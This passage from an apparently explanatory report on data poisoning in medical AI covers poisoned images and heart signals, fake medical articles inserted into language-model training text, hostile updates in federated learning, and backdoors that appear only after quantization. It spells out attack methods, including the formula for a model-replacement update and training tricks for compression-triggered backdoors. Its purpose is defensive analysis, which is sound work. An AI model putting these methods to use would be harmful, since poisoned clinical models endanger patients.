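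The opening example of Abtahi and colleagues also has no artificial trigger. The model fails for a group of patients, and the clean data contain many patients from that group. Suppose that 1% of the million films show early lung cancer, and that a tenth of those come from the targeted group. The training set has 1,000 correctly labelled cancers from the group and 250 poisoned ones, so four out of five labels are still right. The model might become somewhat worse at finding these cancers, but there is no reason to expect it to miss most of them. A larger dataset does dilute the poison in this kind of attack, since with ten times as much clean data, 98% of the labels would be right.

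Abtahi and colleagues describe eight scenarios, including altered radiology archives, manipulated organ-allocation records and a poisoned commercial base model. They state that these are projections, not documented incidents, and give none of them their highest confidence rating. The detection times, often 6 to 12 months and in some cases several years, are also expert judgments, and nobody has measured how long a hospital would take to notice a poisoned model. The summary of their results nevertheless lists the 6-to-12-month range among the empirical findings.

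### What a random check would find

A developer could have a radiologist inspect a random sample of the training images. If the dataset is much larger than the sample, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned image is

chance = 1 − (1 − poisoned share)^(sample size)

If 250 images in a million are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the radiologist would have to inspect about 12,000 images, which would take 100 hours at 30 seconds each.

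If the same 250 images are in a dataset of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and the chance of missing them all is less than one in ten billion. This helps developers of small medical models, who often have small datasets. One of the experiments below uses a public collection of 8,528 ECG recordings, and a team could inspect all of them in a few weeks.

But the reviewer must recognise a poisoned image. If a radiologist recognises only half of the poisoned images that come up, the 22% falls to about 12%. If a clean-label attack uses a faint pattern, the reviewer might inspect all 25 poisoned images in the smaller dataset and approve every one. A visual check works best against false labels and visible marks, so it should accompany automated checks of the files.

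### Experiments on heart signals and brain signals

*SoK* (2024), a survey of security and privacy risks in healthcare AI, includes several new experiments on medical data. One closely resembles the case of the heart-rhythm watch. It used 8,528 single-lead ECG recordings from a public competition, each between 9 and just over 60 seconds long. The target was a 13-layer convolutional network that sorts recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise.

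The attacker added a short wave to recordings as a trigger to make the network classify them as atrial fibrillation. With a wave that took up 2% of a recording's length, poisoning 1% of the training data gave an attack success rate of 0%. Poisoning 5% gave a success rate of 97.67%, while accuracy on clean recordings fell from 85.08% to 83.05%. A developer who had never trained a model on clean data for comparison would have no reason to suspect a problem from an accuracy of 83%.

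The dataset has 8,528 recordings, so 1% is at most 85 recordings and 5% is at most 426. These numbers roughly match the JMIR range of 100 to 500. But the experiment used only one dataset size, so it can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned recordings made the difference.

The attack would be harder to carry out on a real watch. The attacker in *SoK* can change both the training data and the recordings that the model later receives. On a watch, changing the recordings would require interfering with the sensor or the software that passes on its readings. Samsung's watch also converts the pulse into intervals between beats before classifying it, which would remove a small wave unless the wave changed the timing of the detected beats. Both Samsung and Apple require several positive readings before they notify the wearer, so the trigger would have to appear repeatedly. The experiment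 didn't test an attack that suppresses alerts, the more dangerous error, by making "normal rhythm" the target.

*EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) reports similar results for recordings of brain activity. The targets included EEGNet, a compact network designed for these signals, and the trigger was a series of brief pulses. When the researchers added the pulses to test recordings, clean models rarely gave the attacker's answer, but models trained on poisoned data gave it much more often. The usual signal processing did not remove the backdoor. Because an attacker can't easily control exactly when the pulses occur, the researchers also trained models on poisoned examples designed to make the timing less important.

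### Experiments on patient records and medical images

*SoK* also describes an attack on models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The researchers used records from the first 48 hours of care in MIMIC-III, a public database of 53,423 adult admissions. Their trigger shifted measurements that normally vary, such as blood pressure, because a change in a patient's height or sex during a stay would look suspicious. They report that poisoning 1% of the data gave a success rate of 94.05% against logistic regression, one of the smallest models in common use, with minimal loss of accuracy on clean records.

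The 94.05% is hard to interpret without knowing how a clean model responds to the same altered records, as results from another of the survey's experiments show. On the same prediction task, the researchers flipped a random share of the training labels, an untargeted attack. The table gives each model's accuracy on clean test data.

| Model | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped |
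|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.2% | 11.5% |
| Logistic regression | 88.5% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 19.1% |
| Decision tree | 86.5% | 77.6% | 62.8% | 48.2% |
| Small neural network | 89.8% | 87.5% | 80.9% | 42.3% |
| Random forest | 91.2% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 42.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 90.4% | 90.2% | 86.3% | 20.3% |

*SoK* concludes that most models are quite robust, since five of the six lose little accuracy when 10% of the labels are wrong. The support vector machine's results suggest that it may instead be predicting the same outcome for every patient. Its accuracy is 88.5% with correct labels and 11.5% when half of them are wrong. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model first predicted that every patient would survive and later that every patient would die. A model that always predicts survival is useless, but a few false labels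 can't lower its accuracy much.

Logistic regression starts at the same 88.5%. If it also predicted survival for nearly everyone, an attacker whose target was "will survive" could reach a success rate near 94% without poisoning any data. If the target was instead "will die", the attack had a large effect. The other models' accuracy, particularly the random forest's, is better evidence that random label errors do limited damage.

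For images, *Explainability Matters* (2021) tested an attack on a network that identifies several diseases in chest X-rays. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel mark. The study measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC reached 1.00 on marked images, where the attacker's label counted as correct, and 0.85 on clean images. These are the best results, so a typical attack may have worked less well, but they show that a mark of nine pixels can be enough to control a chest X-ray model.

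An untargeted attack on a model that marks organs in abdominal CT scans did much less damage. When *SoK* altered half of the outlined area in 10% of the training examples, the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones fell by only 0.03, to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These experiments suggest that backdoors are a more serious threat to small medical models than random damage to the labels. An attacker who wants to ruin a model has to corrupt a large part of the data, and ordinary testing will probably reveal the result. A backdoor requires corrupting less data and leaves the test results almost unchanged, but the attacker must later get the trigger into a patient's image or recording.

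### False medical claims in training text

A language model can also learn false facts that need no trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), using The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They first sorted its parts by how easily someone could insert misinformation. They classed PubMed, the American database of medical papers, as stable because editors and reviewers control what enters it, and Common Crawl, a copy of much of the open web, as vulnerable. PubMed supplies most of the medical terms in The Pile, but many also come from the web pages.

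Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to write 50,000 fake medical articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. They then trained language models with 1.3 billion weights on 31.4 billion tokens, replacing 0.5% or 1% of the text with some of the fake articles, which were about general medicine, medications or neurosurgery. For some experiments, they also trained models with 4 billion weights on 104.7 billion tokens.

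In the most widely quoted experiment, the researchers replaced a far smaller share, 0.001% of the tokens, with vaccine misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this was one million tokens out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles, and it increased harmful content by 4.8%. People reviewed hundreds of passages the models wrote in response to short prompts about a vaccine's safety or side effects. According to the summary of the study in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on standard tests.

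The attack used eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, but had a much weaker effect. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but the result is consistent with how the attacks work. The Pile contains a lot of accurate text about vaccines that contradicts the false articles, whereas a secret trigger has no clean documents contradicting it.

Even a small increase could matter, because it affects ordinary questions that any user might ask. In the clinic, the attacker wouldn't need access to the laptop, the nurse or the patient's notes. The false claim could appear in a letter without further action by the attacker, and the signing doctor would have to spot it. The models in this study were smaller than the clinic's and had completed only the first stage of training, so it's unclear how much of the effect would remain in a finished product.

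Alber and colleagues also tested a filter for the model's answers. It extracts each medical claim as a triplet, such as "aspirin, treats, headache", and checks it against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. The filter flags claims that have no match. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and about four out of five flagged passages were harmful.

The knowledge graph, with 416,302 triplets, and the matching model, with 110 million weights, would both easily fit on the clinic's laptop. However, the researchers used GPT-4 over the internet to extract the claims. An offline clinic would need a local model for that step, and nobody has shown how well a small one would do it. The graph is also only as reliable as the PubMed papers from which a program compiled it. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues,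 investigates whether an attacker could corrupt such graphs with fake papers written by a language model.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that when a medical language model retrieves documents or acts on a user's behalf, malicious instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. A clinic's model that only reads pasted notes is less exposed to such instructions than one that searches the web.

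### Tracking and filtering the data

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from, who added or changed it, and when. If a developer finds ten suspicious films from the same account, they can use the record to find the account's other films, remove them and retrain the model. The record alone doesn't reveal a poisoned image, because a technician who normally uploads films will leave a normal-looking record. The developer can also limit how many examples any one person contributes. If an attack needs 500 poisoned samples, a limit of 100 per account forces the attacker to use at least five accounts.

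For text, provenance often means choosing trustworthy sources, which can be difficult. Alber and colleagues classified Wikipedia as stable because its editors usually remove vandalism, but they acknowledged that a well-timed edit could survive long enough for someone to copy it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

Filtering can remove exact duplicates, images with identical pixels in one corner, and examples whose labels disagree with a second reader. A more advanced method examines how a trained network responds internally to each example. Poisoned films labelled "no collapsed lung" may produce a different pattern of activity from real healthy films, because the network uses the trigger to classify the poisoned ones. Abtahi and colleagues recommend a version of this method, called spectral signatures, for medical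 imaging. Such filters work only if the trigger leaves a trace that the developer thought to look for. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, none of several possible defences detected and removed the poisoned samples effectively.

A developer can also weaken a backdoor without finding the poisoned data. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that further training on a small amount of trusted, clean data significantly reduced the effect of backdoors across a range of image models. This method doesn't require knowing how the attacker poisoned the data.

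Retraining only a model's final layers on clean data can leave a backdoor in place. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored network on American traffic signs, then retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, because the earlier layers had not been retrained and still responded to it. Retraining every layer takes a lot of computing time for a large model, but very little for a classifier with 100,000 weights. It is harder to get clean data that the attacker could not have reached, such as recordings that the developer's own staff collected and checked.

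A developer should do this work before compression and then test again afterwards, since some backdoor detectors fail on quantized models.

*Explainability Matters* suggests another check, using heat maps that show which parts of an image most influenced the output. If a triage model bases its decision on the corner of a film instead of the lungs, a radiologist may notice. This works for small, visible triggers when someone looks at the map. A trigger spread faintly over the whole image would be much harder to see, and a radiologist has little reason to open the map for a film that the model did not flag.

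### Comparing several models

Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models side by side and investigating cases where the models disagree. Their system, MEDLEY, would compare products from different vendors as well as earlier versions of the same model. If the newest version missed pneumonia in one group of patients while the other models still found it, a radiologist would review those cases. They say that the proposal is unvalidated and that they haven't assessed its cost or how many false alarms it would produce.

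The method is better at detecting errors that affect a whole group than rare triggers. Abtahi and colleagues say that expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If models disagree as often, 10,000 films will produce 300 to 500 ordinary disagreements, and an attacker who uses a trigger on one film will add only one more.

Comparing models also fails if they learned from the same poisoned data. Models from two vendors that used the same poisoned public dataset could give the same wrong answer, even if their networks are very different. Using separate data sources is therefore more important here than using different model designs.

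A hospital workstation could run several networks with 8 million weights each, although buying and maintaining the networks would cost more than running them. A microcontroller patch has no room for a second model, but its manufacturer could compare two models before release, training one on data from half of the contributing hospitals and the other on data from the rest. If only one hospital's data are poisoned, only one model should have the backdoor. The manufacturer would still need test recordings that contain the trigger, or something close to it, to see the difference.

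### Whether privacy law makes poisoning harder to find

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws, mainly the American health privacy law HIPAA and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, protect attackers as well as patients. In their most elaborate scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe invented symptoms. AI note-taking software records the visits, and the health system later trains its models on the notes. Finding the scheme would require comparing visits across many patients, which hospitals often avoid because they worry about breaking the law.

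Their own legal analysis supports a weaker claim. They acknowledge that both laws allow hospitals to process data for healthcare operations and legitimate security purposes under certain conditions, and they call the difficulties "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". They do not measure how much these laws delay detection, and they give the fake-patient scenario their lowest confidence rating.

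Many useful checks also add few privacy problems. A developer that already holds the training images lawfully can search them for repeated marks, have a second radiologist review the labels, or examine how the network responds to each image. None of these checks requires the patients' names. Privacy law matters more when investigators want to combine identifiable records from several hospitals, or when the images never leave the hospital, as in federated learning.

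If a hospital anonymizes a film by deleting the link to its original record, nobody can later check whether the label matches the patient's diagnosis or find out who uploaded the film. The hospital can avoid this by giving each film a random code and keeping the key that matches codes to records. If the developer reports the code of a suspicious film, hospital staff can look up the original record without telling the developer who the patient is.

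## Poisoned updates in federated learning

In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own images and sends out only the changes to the model's weights. Nobody outside the hospital can check those images for false labels or white squares. An intruder on the hospital's training server can also ignore the images and send made-up weight changes.

Hospitals accept this risk because they often cannot pool their images. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, note that imaging models need large datasets from several centres, but the GDPR and patient privacy often prevent those centres from sharing data. A watch maker could likewise train a model on its wearers' pulse recordings without collecting them. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*,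 describe how technology companies already train this way on phones, for next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard and speech recognition in Apple's Siri.

### How the server combines updates

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to the sites, and each site trains it briefly on local data. The site then subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and the difference is its update. In federated averaging, the standard method, the server averages the updates, counting each site in proportion to its number of training examples:

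new weights = old weights + (n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + … + nₖuₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here uᵢ is the update from site *i* and nᵢ is the number of examples at that site. A hospital with 8,000 films has twice the influence of one with 4,000. The server can't see the films, so a hostile hospital could claim to have 80,000. A cap on the number prevents this. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each participant's dataset was also a highly effective defence against poisoned data.

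### Why control of the update matters

A technician who mislabels films influences the hospital's update only indirectly. The hospital's software still computes the update by training on the films, which restricts the values the update can take. An attacker who controls the software can choose the update directly.

Suppose 50 sites of equal size train a model with a single weight, and 49 of them send an update of +0.1. If the last site has mislabelled data, it might send −0.3. The average is then (4.9 − 0.3) / 50 = 0.092, close to the 0.1 expected without the attack. But if the attacker controls the update itself and sends −54.9, the average is (4.9 − 54.9) / 50 = −1. This reverses the direction of training and moves the weight by exactly the amount the attacker chose.

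The attacker can calculate the number to send:

hostile update = number of sites × desired change − sum of the honest updates

This is the basis of model replacement. The attacker trains a copy of the model on clean and triggered examples until it has a backdoor, then calculates the update that turns the shared model into that copy. The attacker doesn't need to know the honest updates exactly, since ignoring them and sending −50 still gives an average of −0.902. Raggio and colleagues cite work by Bagdasaryan and others in which a single compromised participant planted a backdoor this way in one round.

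### Limiting the influence of one site

The simplest defence is clipping, also called norm bounding. The server sets a maximum size for updates and shrinks any that exceed it. With a limit of 0.2, the hostile update of −54.9 becomes −0.2, and the average of the 50 updates is (4.9 − 0.2) / 50 = 0.094.

A real update contains one number for each weight, so the server measures the update's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. An update of (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5. To clip it to a length of 0.2, the server multiplies both numbers by 0.4 and gets (0.12, 0.16). Clipping therefore shortens a hostile update but doesn't change its direction.

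Other defences replace the average. The server can take the median of the 50 values for each weight, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. It can also compare whole updates and select those that resemble each other. Krum, for example, adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and uses the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the chosen updates.

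The last column of the table shows how much these methods reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, which they divided unevenly among 1,000 simulated participants.

| Method | Result in the 50-site example | Accuracy on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −1 | 86.6% |
| Clipping | 0.094 | 86.6% |
| Median | 0.1 | 84.2% |
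| Trimmed mean | 0.1 | 86.6% |
| Krum | 0.1 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.1 | 86.2% |

Krum performs badly because it uses only one site's update in each round and discards what the others learned. Multi-Krum avoids most of this loss but needs enough sites to compare. Under the rule that Shejwalkar and colleagues give, a server set to tolerate one hostile site among 20 can keep at most 15 updates, so it discards at least four honest ones. If there are four sites and one may be hostile, the rule can't be satisfied.

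### Honest hospitals also send unusual updates

In the example, 49 sites agree perfectly and the attacker's number is absurd. Real hospitals have different scanners, patients and labelling habits, so their honest updates differ. A children's hospital might honestly send −0.2 for a weight while general hospitals send values around +0.1. If an attacker also sends −0.2, the server can't use that number to distinguish the attacker from the children's hospital. A strict filter would reject both, and the model would learn less about children.

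An attacker can exploit this variation. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attack called Little Is Enough, in which the attacker estimates the average and standard deviation of the honest updates for each weight. The hostile update is the average plus a small multiple of the standard deviation, so it stays within the normal range. The more the honest hospitals' updates differ, the larger the standard deviation, and the further the attacker can push the model without standing out.

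### Experiments with medical data

Raggio and colleagues tested a model that turns a brain MRI scan into a synthetic CT scan, which radiotherapy planners can use to calculate doses. The network has about 27 million weights, roughly three times as many as the model in the X-ray triage example. They simulated federated training on data from four real centres, then tested the model on 23 patients from a fifth centre that took no part in training.

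In each run, one centre, 25% of the sites, was hostile. Its scans were corrupted with random noise at three strengths. The table gives the average error at the fifth centre, in Hounsfield units, for the weakest and strongest noise. Hounsfield units are the density scale of CT scans, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Without poisoning, the error was 107 with averaging and 109 with the median.

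| Hostile centre | Patients there | 10% noise, average | 10% noise, median | 100% noise, average | 100% noise, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 111 | 111 | 192 | 115 |
| B | 14 | 104 | 108 | 223 | 111 |
| C | 21 | 119 | 109 | 624 | 124 |
| D | 29 | 121 | 109 | 787 | 131 |

With averaging, one centre that trained on pure noise could make the shared model useless. The damage was worst when the hostile centre was one of the two largest, as expected from the weighting in the formula. The median prevented most of the damage, but when centre D was hostile, the error at centre C was still 127, compared with 98 without an attack.

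When centre B added weak noise (10%), the error at the fifth centre was slightly lower than with no attack, so the effect was too small to separate from ordinary variation. Raggio and colleagues warn that slight poisoning may look like natural differences between centres, and that routine checks of whether a scan looks anatomically plausible could miss a small, consistent error in density. They tested only attacks that corrupted the data. A centre that chose its update directly could do more damage.

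In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in CLIP, a model that links images with text, using five simulated sites and small public medical images. With plain averaging of the sites' updates, the attack success rate was 99.9% on colon tissue and 100% on kidney cells, but accuracy on clean images fell from 84.7% to 18.7% for colon tissue and from 59.0% to 32.1% for kidney cells. The success rates alone don't show that the attack would go unnoticed. A model that gave the attacker's answer for every image would also have a success rate of 100%, but any developer who tested it would notice the fault.

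Their results for FedProx, a variant that penalises sites whose models move far from the shared model, are more worrying. On colon tissue, the attack succeeded on about 51% of triggered images, while clean accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 75.5% without an attack. On kidney cells, it succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images, and clean accuracy fell by only one percentage point, to 45.0%. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss both backdoors. The colon result is more relevant to a working product because the kidney model was too inaccurate for medical use even without the attack.

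*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) reports that attacks by two of ten simulated sites reduced accuracy from 94% to between 75% and 84%, and that its defences restored accuracy to between 91% and 93%. The model had about 15,000 weights, and the dataset had 569 breast tumour samples, with about 40 training samples at each site. The paper is weak evidence because it states that attack success rates "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values" and that the detection scores are expected values. The test set also had only 86 samples, so misclassifying one more sample lowers accuracy by more than one percentage point.

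### From millions of phones to 20 hospitals

Earlier researchers had claimed that a single hostile participant could stop federated averaging from working. Shejwalkar and colleagues disputed this for systems that train on phones. They argued that an attacker could realistically control the updates of at most 0.01% of participants, or feed false data to 0.1%. Attack papers often assumed 25%, which for a keyboard app with a billion installations would mean 250 million phones. Phones for such an attack cost about $25 each, not counting the work of breaking into them and keeping the hostile software up to date.

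In their largest test, 34,000 simulated participants trained a model to recognise handwritten characters, and the server selected 50 of them in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% are hostile, there are about three hostile participants, and the chance that a given round includes one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50 ≈ 0.5%

A hostile participant takes part in only two or three of the 500 rounds. With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. For handwriting, the paper reports a loss of 10 percentage points in its introduction but about 2 in its results section.

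Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that with averaging, the model stops learning once the server selects one participant with a hostile update. Their results do not show that averaging withstands such an update, because they scored each model by the best accuracy it reached in any round, including the rounds before the attack. An operator would get that accuracy only by saving earlier versions of the model and going back to the best one.

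Rare selection also offers less protection as rounds get larger. According to the paper, a real system may select up to 5,000 participants in a round. If 0.01% of participants are hostile, about 39% of such rounds would include at least one, and plain averaging would soon fail. With clipping or another robust method, however, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were hostile. The case that phone-scale systems can resist poisoning is therefore strongest when the server clips updates. A maker of a popular watch could probably rely on the same defence against attacks that reduce overall accuracy.

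With 20 hospitals, the server normally uses every hospital in every round, so one hostile hospital supplies 5% of the updates, 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. With plain averaging, that hospital can replace the model in any round. Clipping updates to 0.2 would limit the damage in the one-weight example, where the average would be (1.9 − 0.2) / 20 = 0.085, but the attacker could push in the same direction every round.

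Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, without testing the claim, that this kind of attack is impractical because hospitals are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained software, and an intruder would have to stay in the system for a long time. Their argument is reasonable for a deliberate attack by a hospital's management, which would risk lawsuits and criminal charges, but weaker for an intruder or a single employee because hospitals patch their systems slowly. Model replacement can also work in one round, so an attacker who acts near the end of training may not need to stay for long.

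Shejwalkar and colleagues tested poisoned data with 50 institutions and found no effect, even with plain averaging. They assumed that a small percentage of the people who contribute data, such as patients, were hostile, so honest data outweighed the poisoned data. Raggio and colleagues corrupted the whole dataset of one centre out of four, which may explain why their results for synthetic CT scans were different.

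Both sets of experiments measured overall damage, which a backdoor does not need to cause. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple false labels can plant a backdoor in federated learning even with state-of-the-art defences. The reassuring result for phones therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor in a watch, and it is even weaker evidence about a model that 20 hospitals train together.

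A small group of hospitals has some advantages. The coordinator knows every participant and can require secure logins and inspections. Comparing every pair of updates takes 190 comparisons for 20 hospitals, but about 12.5 million for 5,000 phones. The coordinator can also keep a signed record of each update, so investigators can trace a bad one to its source. Alruwaili and Moulahi store fingerprints of the updates on a blockchain for this purpose. Investigators can use such a record to check whether anyone altered an update afterwards, but not whether the update was hostile when it was submitted.

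### Hiding updates makes them harder to inspect

Updates can reveal information about patients. Raggio and colleagues simulated an attack from the server to determine whether particular scans were in a centre's training data. The attack's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. The attacker already had the original scans, which made this a best case for the attack.

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 0.1, 0.2 and −5:

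| Hospital | Update | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | +3 (with B), +8 (with C) | 11.1 |
| B | 0.2 | −3 (with A), +2 (with C) | −0.8 |
| C | −5 | −8 (with A), −2 (with B) | −15 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the values the server receives add up to −4.7, the true sum of the updates. The server can compute the average but can't tell whose update was −5.

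In the experiment, secure aggregation lowered the attacker's AUROC to between 0.23 and 0.56, with little change in the quality of the synthetic scans. Raggio and colleagues describe this range as near random, but reversing the attacker's guesses at centre A, where the AUROC was 0.23, would give 0.77. That centre had only 15 patients, so the result could be due to chance, but it is worth testing again.

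The same secrecy hinders defences against poisoning. The server needs each hospital's values to compute a median, compare updates or clip them individually, but secure aggregation gives it only the sum. It could ask each hospital to clip its own update, but a hostile hospital would not comply. Raggio and colleagues tested secure aggregation and the median separately, so their results don't show that a project can get the benefits of both at once.

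One compromise is to divide the 20 hospitals into four groups of five, use secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the four group averages. If one hospital sends −54.9 and the rest send 0.1, that hospital's group averages −10.9 and the other three average 0.1, so the median is still 0.1. But if two hospitals in different groups send −54.9, two of the four averages are −10.9 and the median falls to −5.4. The median of all 20 individual updates would still have been 0.1. Larger groups protect patients better but give the server fewer values to compare.

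Hospitals could also attach a cryptographic proof that each update is within the size limit, or have the server inspect updates inside a trusted execution environment that hides them from the server's operator. Both options add cost and complexity, and neither would detect a malicious update that resembles a legitimate one.

If the hospitals trust the organisation that runs the server, they may reasonably let it inspect individual updates under a strict contract. If they don't, secure aggregation is the safer choice for patients, but the project then depends more on controlling who can send updates. Either way, the server can test each new model on clean images that no participant supplied and return to the previous version if accuracy drops. This test would catch the useless models in the synthetic CT experiment, but probably not a backdoor.

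## Backdoors that appear only after compression

Poisoned data and hostile updates leave a backdoor in the model that the developer tests, so a good detector might find it. An attacker can also build a model that answers correctly at full precision, even when the trigger is present, and misbehaves only after someone compresses it.

### How rounding can change an answer

Suppose a tiny model multiplies its two inputs by weights of 0.16 and −0.14, adds the results, and then adds a fixed number (the bias) of −0.05. It raises an alarm when the score is negative. If both inputs are 1, the score is

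0.16 − 0.14 − 0.05 = −0.03

and the model raises the alarm. The developer then quantizes the weights with a rounding step of 0.1 and keeps the bias at full precision. The weights become 0.2 and −0.1, and the score becomes

0.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05

The alarm is lost. The table shows what happens if each input can be 0 or 1.

| Inputs | Score before compression | Score after compression | Alarm before | Alarm after |
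|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 0 | 0.11 | 0.15 | No | No |
| 0 and 1 | −0.19 | −0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 1 | −0.03 | 0.05 | Yes | No |

The two versions disagree only when both inputs are 1. If the test data never contain that combination, the developer will find no difference between the versions, and an attacker can use the combination as a trigger.

An attacker can produce this result deliberately because many full-precision models turn into the same compressed model. With a step of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2, and every weight between −0.15 and −0.05 becomes −0.1. The attacker first decides what the compressed model should do, then publishes whichever full-precision weights within those ranges look harmless. For a step *s* and a stored integer *q*, the range is

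s × (q − ½) to s × (q + ½)

Compression rounds a range of possible values for each weight to a single value. A model with 8 million weights has 8 million such ranges, and the attacker can choose a value within each. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione et al., 2026) proves that two full-precision models can round to the same compressed model but behave differently. Testing the full-precision model therefore can't guarantee that the compressed one will behave the same way.

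Rounding to 8 bits changes each weight only slightly. If the step is 0.005, a weight changes by at most 0.0025. But if a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs of 1 and every rounding error has the same sign, its total can change by as much as 2.5. In an ordinary model, the errors are a mixture of positive and negative and largely cancel out, but the attacker chooses weights whose errors add up.

### How an attacker trains such a model

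One method trains both versions together. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021), the attacker compresses the model again at every training step and minimises a combined loss:

total loss = loss of the full-precision model, with correct labels on all images + loss of the compressed model, with correct labels on clean images and the attacker's label on triggered ones

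Dardini and colleagues adapted the second method from an earlier attack on language models. The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves at every precision. Next, they calculate how far each weight can move without changing its compressed value. Finally, they train the model on clean examples, and whenever a weight leaves its range, they move it back to the nearest edge. The full-precision model learns to behave well, but every weight still rounds to the same number as before, so compression brings the bad behaviour back.

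Both methods assume that the attacker supplies the original model. The attacker could also be either of two other people, and each case needs a different check.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Why testing the original model doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supplier | The full-precision weights | The backdoor doesn't work until someone compresses the model |
| Whoever compresses the model | The compression tool or service | The original model is clean |
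| The supplier of a teacher model | The outputs from which a student model learns | The student is a new model with its own weights |

### Image models from a hostile supplier

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) tested several attacks on networks that classify small photographs. In the crudest attack, a ResNet18 network was 93.2% accurate at 32 bits but 10.0% accurate at 8 bits, no better than guessing among ten classes. A clean version was 93.6% accurate at both precisions. Any developer who tested the 8-bit model would notice this attack.

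An attack on one class is harder to notice. At 32 bits, the altered ResNet18 recognised 98.9% of images in the target class. At 8 bits it recognised none of them, but its accuracy on the other nine classes was still 92.4%. Overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 83.2% because the target class made up a tenth of the images. If the target were a finding present in 1% of chest films, missing every case would lower overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. Developers should therefore check the compressed model's accuracy for each finding separately.

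An attacker has to train a model deliberately to get these results. When Hong and colleagues added random noise to the weights of 40 clean networks, compression usually reduced accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points. In 40 networks with ordinary backdoors, compression changed the attack success rate by about 9.6 points on average.

They also built a backdoor that needs both compression and a trigger. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicated it on the same photographs and found a success rate above 90% at 8 bits. Tian and colleagues tested similar backdoors on three networks, also at 8 bits.

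| Network | Success rate on small photographs | Success rate on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.7% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 80.0% | 99.9% |
| MobileNet | 99.8% | 73.9% |

Before compression, the networks' accuracy on images with the trigger was within 1.3 percentage points of their accuracy on clean images. Where the table shows lower averages, the results varied widely between repeated runs. The 80.0% average, for example, has a standard deviation of 37.2 points, so the attack must have worked poorly in some runs. An attacker could train several models and publish the one in which the attack works best.

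The attacker doesn't need to know every detail of the compression. The tool that Tian and colleagues used runs a sample of images through the network to choose scales for the network's intermediate values. When they used images unlike the training data for this step, the attack's average success rates were still between 56.5% and 98.9%.

Hong and colleagues also planted a quantization-activated backdoor in simulated federated learning, using several hostile participants. Hospitals that train a model together could miss such a backdoor, because the server usually tests the full-precision model after each round. A project that will ship an 8-bit model should also test that version during training.

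### Language models and GGUF files

The clinic's language model is more exposed because many people share compressed models on public websites. A common format is GGUF, which the programs llama.cpp and Ollama use to run models on ordinary computers. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 70,000 models compressed with the format's most popular family of methods.

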